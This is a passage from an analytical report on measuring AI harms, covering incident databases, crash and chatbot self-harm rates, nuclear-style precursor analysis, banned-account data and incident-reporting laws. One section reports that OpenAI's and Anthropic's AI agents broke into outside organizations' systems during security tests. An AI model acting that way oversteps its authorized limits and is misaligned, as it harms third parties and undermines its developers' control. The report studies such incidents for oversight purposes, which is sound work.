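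Even the main label depended on a judgment. Under the six-phase rule, the period after March 2022 was "Endemic Mitigated", meaning that controls were containing the harm. The researchers preferred "Endemic Unmitigated" because they knew of no outside measure that had reduced the risk for long. They may be right, but the two labels would lead a government to opposite conclusions about whether existing controls are enough.

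The forecasts were no more certain. Three statistical methods applied to the same series predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to answer a narrower question, which is whether harm grew faster than exposure between two periods. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in each period and compare their growth:

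change in harm per exposure = (harm in period 2 / harm in period 1) ÷ (exposure in period 2 / exposure in period 1)

Harm is Escalating if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and Mitigating if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls. It is Concentrating if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and Receding if both fall.

Analysts use an official count if one exists. Otherwise they combine partial sources, and if those are inadequate they ask experts for a range. They abstain if the experts cannot agree or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They also label the harm Unclassifiable if they can't tell which trend is growing faster. The number of cases in an incident database is only a minimum for the true number.

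The method reports how uncertain each classification is. If an analyst gives an estimate of 1,000 an uncertainty factor of 2, they think the true value is probably between 500 and 2,000. A computer draws many values from such ranges and calculates how much weight each category should have.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a database records 10% of cases and the true number rises from 200 to 300, the count rises from 20 to 30, which is the correct 50% increase. But if the share recorded also rises to 15%, the count more than doubles, from 20 to 45.

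The share of AI incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is likely to change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, in which case the AIID would increasingly underestimate the growth in harm.

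### A crash rate under changing rules

The method suits driverless cars best. Their crash rate in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, because mileage grew 3.3-fold while reported crashes grew only 1.9-fold. The method gives Mitigating a weight of 91%.

However, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects the crash reports, changed its reporting rules during the second year. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies no longer have to report crashes involving less than $1,000 in damage, according to the Automotive Service Association (2025). FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that they no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported. NHTSA warns that several companies may have reported the same crash. Both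 changes would lower the 2025 count even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

If the rate had stayed at 9.4, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025, 740 more than the 1,021 that companies reported. The new rules are unlikely to have removed that many reports. But the mileage is also uncertain. If it was about 136 million, the lower of the figures implied by Waymo's two possible market shares, about 260 missing reports would explain the whole fall. That is roughly a third of the reports due after mid-June under the old rules, which is possible. The rate probably fell, but 91% looks too confident.

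Mengesha and colleagues had NHTSA's count for this example, so they did not need the AIID. Their most convincing classification is therefore not evidence that news-based databases can track a rate.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case study does use incident databases. It covers conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a harm if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage them.

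The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but some of the 2025 entries describe a general problem rather than a single event. A language model estimated that the entries represented 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The number of incidents therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore relied on figures from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

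OpenAI had also published the share of undesired responses its models gave in challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. From this the researchers estimated that the share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Multiplying these shares by the number of conversations gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

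The harm trend depends on the exposure trend, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's percentages. Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives an average of those percentages, 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The number of users affects only how much weight each month receives. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation is thus OpenAI's assessment of its own models, applied to all its competitors. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% during this period, and Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini.

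The method gives Mitigating a weight of only 58.6%, with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. But it draws the errors in harm and exposure independently, even though both estimates use the same data. It also can't detect an error in OpenAI's percentages. If newer models did well in OpenAI's evaluation but worse in very long conversations, the real improvement would be smaller.

Even if the estimate of 2.4 million is ten times too high, the AIID's two incidents in 2024 are a tiny fraction of the total. Those incidents are still useful because they describe people who died, which OpenAI's percentages do not. But the fall in bad responses doesn't show that deaths per conversation fell too.

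### Harms they could not classify

Mengesha and colleagues abstained in three of their five examples. The table gives the number of matching AIID incidents and the most important missing figures.

| Harm | AIID incidents | Missing figures | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | Not used | Exact mileage for 2025 | Mitigating |
| Harmful chatbot responses about self-harm | 2 in 2024, 12 in 2025 | Data from most companies | Mitigating |
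| AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms | 1, then 2 a year later | Attempted attacks, AI's role in breaches | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests due to facial recognition | 6 in 2022, 6 in 2024 | Total wrongful arrests, searches by local police | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams | 13 in 2024, 21 in 2025 | Attempted scams, share using deepfakes | Unclassifiable |

For cyberattacks, the best available figures came from the telecommunications company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The number of breaches it counted at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two years, but the number in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the firm's size in most of these cases, so the fall among large firms may only reflect which cases had that information. The figures also don't show which attackers used AI, and Mengesha and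 colleagues had no way to count failed attacks.

Investment scams were better documented. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI had not published an equivalent figure for 2024. Victims may not realize that a video was fake, and many never complain. One estimate, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, is that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or consumer body.

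Security companies have reported large increases in deepfake attempts, but they measured different things, from face-swap attacks to fake calls to customer service centers. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, which would have classified the scams as Mitigating. The researchers abstained because they could not estimate either trend well enough.

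They single out deliberate harm as especially difficult because attackers conceal their attempts. But the method also failed for wrongful arrests, which are not deliberate attacks, because nobody counts local police searches. A law could require police departments to publish that number, but it could not make criminals report their failed attacks. Banks and AI companies could report the ones they detect.

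### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists. This is called capture–recapture, after a method of counting wild animals. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list contains 60 cases of a harm, another contains 40, and 8 cases appear on both. The second list has found 8 of the first list's 60 cases, or about 13%. If it finds the same share of all cases, its 40 cases are about 13% of the total:

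total cases = (60 × 40) / 8 = 300

Together the lists contain 92 different cases, so about 208 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. If 4 cases had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 600, and if 15 had, it would be 160.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. Two news-based databases violate that assumption, because a case no journalist covers is unlikely to reach either. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, probably draw on many of the same sources. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes both databases, and the similar AIAAIC repository, as relying mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports.

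If the example really had 300 cases but journalists covered only 100 of them, both lists would draw only from those 100. Even if the editors of the two lists chose independently, the formula would miss the other 200 cases. The second list would include about 40% of the first list's 60 cases, or 24, and the formula would give (60 × 40) / 24 = 100, which is the number of cases in the news.

Duplicates can cause the opposite error. AIM groups articles within a four-day window, so it may treat later coverage of the same event as a new incident. An analyst who fails to match these entries to those in the AIID will find too little overlap between the databases and overestimate the number of cases.

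Agarwal and Nene compared the AIID with AIAAIC, which had 905 incidents in May 2024, but did not report how many incidents were in both. Even that number would not show how many AI harms there were. A better second list would come from sources that don't depend on the news, such as hospitals or insurers. It still may not be fully independent of the first, because serious cases are more likely to reach both a hospital and a newspaper.

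### What a trend in common harms says about catastrophes

News-based databases work best for sudden, visible harms that clearly involve AI. They can show that a harm has happened, provide a minimum count and preserve details that official statistics omit. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) argue that the AIID is also valuable for studying how companies and governments respond to failures, even though sampling bias strongly affects its statistics.

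To measure a trend, researchers need good data on both harm and exposure. They have such data for self-driving cars and, less reliably, for chatbot conversations about self-harm. Bank and police records might eventually let them track some common scams. For most other AI harms, a rising incident count is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the rate is rising.

Even a reliable trend in a common harm might be little help in estimating the risk of catastrophic misuse. Voice-cloning scams could double because the software became cheaper, while someone trying to grow a virus would still need laboratory skills. A rise in AI-assisted hacking of hospitals would be more relevant to the risk of an attack on a power grid, because both take some of the same skills. But causing a long blackout also requires knowledge of electrical equipment that hospital hackers may not have.

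Clauset and Woodard's work on terrorism gives some support for learning about large attacks from smaller ones, because the share of deadly attacks that killed at least 10 people stayed about the same as attacks became more frequent. If that also held for AI-assisted attacks, twice as many small attacks would mean about twice as many large ones. But AI could multiply petty fraud without affecting large attacks, or help a few skilled groups do much more damage while the number of small attacks stayed the same.

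The AIID's vehicle incidents can't show whether small harms predict large ones. Abraham and colleagues weighted each incident by severity and found a slight upward trend (p = 0.078), while the unweighted count was flat. However, they based severity on ratings of national security impact, and no incident received the top rating, even though some crashes were fatal.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that less serious incidents may precede every serious one, and that responding to fast-growing types of incident could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. They did not test this idea. It is plausible for harms that develop gradually, but a decline in common harms could give false reassurance. If AI companies blocked most ordinary scammers, the number of scams would fall, but a well-funded group running its own copy of a model would be unaffected.

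## Attempts, near misses and developers' records as earlier evidence

The idea that lesser incidents precede serious ones has guided nuclear regulators for decades. If catastrophes are too rare to count, analysts can count precursor events, which are attempts, near misses or partial failures that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. They then estimate how likely each one was to end badly:

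catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

Precursors happen often enough for a few years of records to be useful. The second factor is harder to obtain, and nobody has measured it for AI misuse.

### Near misses at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The program tries to anticipate severe damage to reactor cores. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how it works.

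The law requires nuclear plants to report any failure or weakening of a safety function. Analysts select the events that could contribute to core damage, such as a loss of outside power. They trace each one through an event tree, a diagram that branches at every safety system according to whether it works. In a hypothetical example, a plant lost outside power but its core was not damaged. The plant's backup generators fail 1 time in 100, and when they do, the operators restore power too late 1 time in 50. The event therefore had a 1 in 5,000 chance of damaging the core.

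Analysts turn these chances into a rate by adding them up for all the precursors in a period and dividing by the number of reactor-years (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). Sattison's figures for 1996 allow a rough version of this calculation. He gives the number of precursors in each probability range, and the table uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

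| Chance of core damage | Precursors in 1996 | Middle value | Expected core damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 316 | 0.0032 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 3,160 | 0.0006 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 1 in 316,000 | 0.00002 |
| Total | 14 | | 0.0039 |

With about 100 reactors in the country, the estimate is 0.0039 / 100, or about one core damage event every 25,000 reactor-years. No American reactor suffered core damage that year, so the rule of three alone would show only that the rate was probably below one every 33 reactor-years.

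A single event accounts for about 80% of the total. If the plant had not reported it, the estimate would have been a fifth as high. More recent data are similarly lopsided. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which carried about 65% of the risk.

The NRC can trust its reports because its inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties for hiding an event are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, inspectors found one of the ten precursors in 2024 at a plant that had not filed an event report on it.

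The number of precursors can be misleading without the probability that each would lead to core damage. For 1969–79, analysts examined about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 core damages per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980–81, they found another 58 in only two years, but the estimated rate was about 14 times lower. Plants were better protected after Three Mile Island, so each precursor was less dangerous.

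Specialists still dispute the absolute numbers. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because the core was damaged, but Wheatley and colleagues argue that this gives the accident too much weight, since the valve that stuck open might have closed. They also cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the notable American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Nobody can prove that the model of one Swiss plant is complete, even though it covers more than 200 kinds of triggering event and has over 10,000 pages of documentation.

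### Attacks have no event tree

Suppose investigators learn of four serious attempts a year to make a contagious pathogen with help from AI. If 1 in 1,000 such attempts would cause an epidemic, we should expect an epidemic every 250 years, and if 1 in 50 would, every 12 or 13 years. Four failed attempts a year are consistent with both rates, and it would take decades of failures to tell the two rates apart.

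Engineers can estimate how often a backup generator fails because plants test their generators regularly. Nobody can test attackers this way to see how often they succeed, because that would mean letting some attacks continue to the end. Righetti's model is in effect an event tree for one kind of attack, but its probabilities are mostly judgments, with ranges of up to a hundredfold.

The chance of success also changes as AI improves. If attempts fell from four a year to two while a new model raised the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the risk would rise fivefold. Known attempts may be a poor guide to undetected ones, because an attacker who can avoid the police may also be better at making a pathogen.

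In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic describe a risk score for people who misuse the company's Claude models. It rates each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed and how much damage followed or could have followed. They considered multiplying these factors, as traditional risk equations do, but working malware with no known victim would then have scored zero, and they wanted such cases to stand out. As they acknowledge, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It therefore cannot supply the missing probability in the precursor formula.

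Defenders of precursor analysis can reply that attempts are informative even when the chance that an attempt succeeds is unknown. If serious attempts double over six months while the models and safeguards stay the same, the risk has probably about doubled too, because the chance of success cancels out of the ratio. This works only over short periods, and only if the people making the attempts are about as skilled as before.

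Precursors can also show which barriers are failing. Suppose ten people ask a chatbot for help growing a pathogen one year, and it refuses them all, and they give up. The next year, three out of ten get usable instructions and are stopped only because a DNA supplier refuses their orders. The number of attempts is the same in both years, but in the second year three people came within one barrier of making the pathogen. A government wouldn't need to know the exact risk to decide that DNA suppliers should screen every order, or that the company should find out why its safeguards failed.

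This reply justifies collecting evidence of precursors, which can help a government decide where to strengthen its defenses. It doesn't provide a background rate, so the government still wouldn't know how often those defenses will be overwhelmed.

### Why aviation reports are not used for rates

Pilots report near misses mainly so that others can learn from them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA chose NASA because it was independent and had no power to punish anyone.

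That reassurance seems to have worked. The system has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that other sources missed. But FAA's *Business Rules* state that fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that NASA does not verify them. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset. Still, if several pilots write that two taxiways are easy to confuse, an airport can change the signs without knowing how often pilots confuse them.

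NASA also tried surveying pilots to track safety incidents. Wood (2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*) reported that a review found the results should not be used to measure rates or trends. Aviation has better figures for some narrower events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA, although at least ten smaller reporting systems had to supplement the main one.

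American railroads copied the ASRS with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought the program was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programs jointly with labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

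Attackers, unlike pilots, have no reason to report their failures. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots use, does not process reports that contain information about crimes. NASA forwards those to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

Other people could report attempted misuse, though. An engineer at an AI company might notice that a filter let a dangerous request through, or a DNA supplier might receive a suspicious order. Each could report whether a barrier failed or held, which is close to what nuclear plants report to the NRC. Confidentiality would help, since a company may fear lawsuits if it admits that its safeguards failed.

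### Counting the accounts that companies ban

AI companies already have a large record of attempted misuse in the accounts they ban. Verizon included some of this material in its annual report on data breaches, announced on May 19, 2026 (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Security Point Break (2026) reports that the material covered 793 malicious actors from Anthropic's enforcement data and that the median actor sought AI help with 15 hacking techniques. Guru and colleagues later extended the data from 11 months to 12 and analyzed 832 accounts.

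Neither 793 nor 832 is the number of people who misused Claude for hacking, or even the number Anthropic caught. Anthropic investigated and banned more accounts over that year, and Guru and colleagues selected the 832 because there was enough detail about them to identify the techniques.

The accounts are useful evidence of what these people wanted. About two-thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is a later and more dangerous stage of an attack. Verizon concluded that attackers were mostly using AI to automate and scale techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, according to News Times' *AI related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026). Verizon warned that this assessment might already be out of date, and its data did not cover Anthropic's more capable Mythos model.

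Trends in these records are harder to interpret. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They argue that attackers were using Claude for riskier work, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts went from about 0.5 in the first half to about 1.3 in the second. Even if attackers had behaved exactly as before, the ratio would have risen this much if Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts and no better at finding low-risk ones. An improvement that large in six months may be unlikely, but Guru and colleagues do not give the detection rates that would rule it out.

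The same doubt applies to other companies' figures. News Times quotes the security company CrowdStrike as saying attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. Part of that rise could have come from investigators getting better at recognizing AI use, or from existing attackers adopting AI.

### What companies would have to disclose

The number of bans depends on two quantities:

banned accounts = malicious accounts × share that the company detects

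If a company bans 500 accounts in one year and 1,000 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may just have hired more investigators. Three further numbers would help outsiders tell which happened.

Interpreting a developer's count of banned accounts requires, among other figures, the number of accounts it reviewed. If bans doubled from 500 to 1,000 while reviews rose from 10,000 to 40,000, the share of reviewed accounts that were banned fell from 5% to 2.5%. This doesn't prove that misuse became less common, because investigators usually start with the most suspicious accounts, so extra reviews tend to find proportionally fewer offenders.

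A random sample would avoid this bias. If reviewers checked 100,000 accounts chosen at random and found 20 malicious ones, a company with 500 million accounts could estimate that about 100,000 of them were malicious. The sample would still miss malicious users whose activity looked innocent, and reviewers or software would have to examine the conversations of many harmless people.

The company could also publish its detection rate, which it might estimate by having testers imitate attackers and counting how many it caught. If it caught 15 out of 100 testers in the first year and 30 out of 100 in the second, then 500 bans in the first year and 1,000 in the second would both imply about 3,300 malicious accounts. Bans would have doubled with no change in misuse. The estimate could be inaccurate, however, because real attackers may be much better or worse at hiding than the testers.

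Finally, outsiders would need to know total use, in users and queries, to see whether a rise in bans only reflected the company's growth. Companies have disclosed little about this. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which major developers scored just 15% on average for information about how people use their models and with what effects, their lowest score in any area. They suggest that the websites that host AI models could publish periodic counts of downloads and queries. These counts would give at least a rough measure of exposure for openly released models, but they wouldn't show what people did with a model after downloading it.

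With all these numbers, an analyst could estimate how often people try to misuse one company's models for something as common as hacking. Attempts at catastrophic misuse are much rarer. If only five of a billion users were trying to make a pathogen, a random sample of 100,000 accounts would almost certainly miss them all. Descriptions of individual cases, detailed enough to show which barriers failed, would probably be more useful than an estimated rate.

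### Delays before a case becomes public

Companies' disclosures, like news reports, arrive late. Anthropic made the GTG-1002 espionage campaign public in November 2025, about two months after detecting it.

Two incidents in 2026 show the stages of delay more clearly. In both, a company's own AI agents got into outside systems during security tests, so neither was misuse. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, both from August 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Detailed reports followed on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack began.

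The other incident became public on July 30, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of those tests took place at least three months before the disclosure. An analyst counting incidents like these on July 15 would have missed both incidents.

These companies were investigating their own tests and had access to their own records. Delays could easily be longer when a human attacker is trying to hide. A three-month delay is a particular problem in AI because a company may have replaced the model by the time anyone learns what it did.

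### What the law requires companies to report

Several new laws require AI companies to report incidents, which should reduce the dependence on news stories and voluntary disclosures.

The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. Mengesha and colleagues explain that under Article 73, reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, go to national authorities. Under Article 55, reports about general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, go to the EU's AI Office. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, is more relevant to catastrophic misuse of a chatbot.

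Article 73 will probably produce few reports for some time. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, postponed the duties on some high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 and on others until August 2, 2028.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A foiled attempt to cause such harm doesn't qualify. Mengesha and colleagues add that no authority is required to combine or publish the reports. The Act also requires companies to monitor their systems after release but doesn't specify how to analyze the data, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

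California's SB 53 requires the few companies that develop the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include some security breaches and losses of control over a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers a similar range of developers and incidents.

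Mengesha and colleagues write that neither state law requires public disclosure. That is true of individual reports, but SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymized summary each year from 2027. In December 2025, New York's governor announced that a new state office would also issue annual reports.

| Rule | Cases | Exposure | Near misses | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
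| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | No | No | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | No | No | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and losses of control | No | Some losses of control | Anonymized annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | No | Similar to SB 53 | Annual reports planned |

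None of these four rules requires companies to report the number of users or queries alongside the incidents. The rules also leave out the most informative precursors. If a company stopped someone who had already obtained most of the instructions for a biological weapon, it would generally have no duty to report the case, because nobody was harmed and the model worked as instructed. The laws would therefore produce reliable records of catastrophic misuse only after the kind of attack they are meant to prevent.

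### Arguments for adverse-event reporting

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue for going further, with a government system for reporting AI harms that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They expect that it could reveal unanticipated harms, encourage companies to fix problems before they become expensive, help companies and governments coordinate, and cost less than most other regulation because companies would have to report only when something went wrong. SB 53 partly follows this recommendation, since members of the public can also report critical safety incidents.

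The argument about cost is the least convincing of the four. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, but say the benefits probably far exceed this. That may be right for cyberattacks, which already do enormous damage, but nobody has made a comparable calculation for AI.

They also warn that people may not comply, since many bad reactions to vaccines go unreported even where the law requires doctors to report them. In their view, reporting works best when companies and regulators both want to prevent the harm. Catastrophic misuse seems to meet this condition, because no AI company wants its chatbot to help cause an epidemic. But a company might still hesitate to report a near miss if the report could delay its next model or help someone sue it.

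Wei and Heim see this as a conflict between learning and accountability, and suggest a separate system for each. A system designed for learning should protect the people who report, while one designed for accountability has to be able to punish those responsible. Compulsory reporting can change behavior as well as collect information. In one study Wei and Heim cite, requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Companies also exploited gaps in the rules. In some states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

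For catastrophic misuse, the most important proposal is to include near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI misuse followed a similar pattern, near misses would provide much more evidence than attacks. But those ratios come from medical accidents, and there is no reason to expect them to hold when someone is trying to do harm.

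Regulators would also have to choose between adapting the reporting criteria and keeping them comparable over time. Bommasani and colleagues want to begin with a narrow list of harms and revise it as new harms appear, which makes sense for a technology that changes quickly. But Sattison concludes that the NRC's precursor reports cannot show overall risk trends because the agency changed its selection criteria and models so often. Regulators could keep a small set of definitions fixed for many years and count new categories separately.

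In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also propose that a developer could earn an exemption from some compulsory reporting by testing its models thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This would reward testing but make the counts harder to use. If half of all developers qualified, reported incidents might fall by half without any improvement in safety. A regulator could reward testing in another way instead, such as with lower fees.

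Publishing every detail of a near miss would also be dangerous. Wei and Heim note that information about misuse carries its own risks, since a full account of how someone got past a chatbot's safeguards could help the next attacker. A public summary could give the number of attempts, the type of weapon and the barrier that stopped each one. Only the government and the other AI companies would receive the instructions for repeating an attempt.
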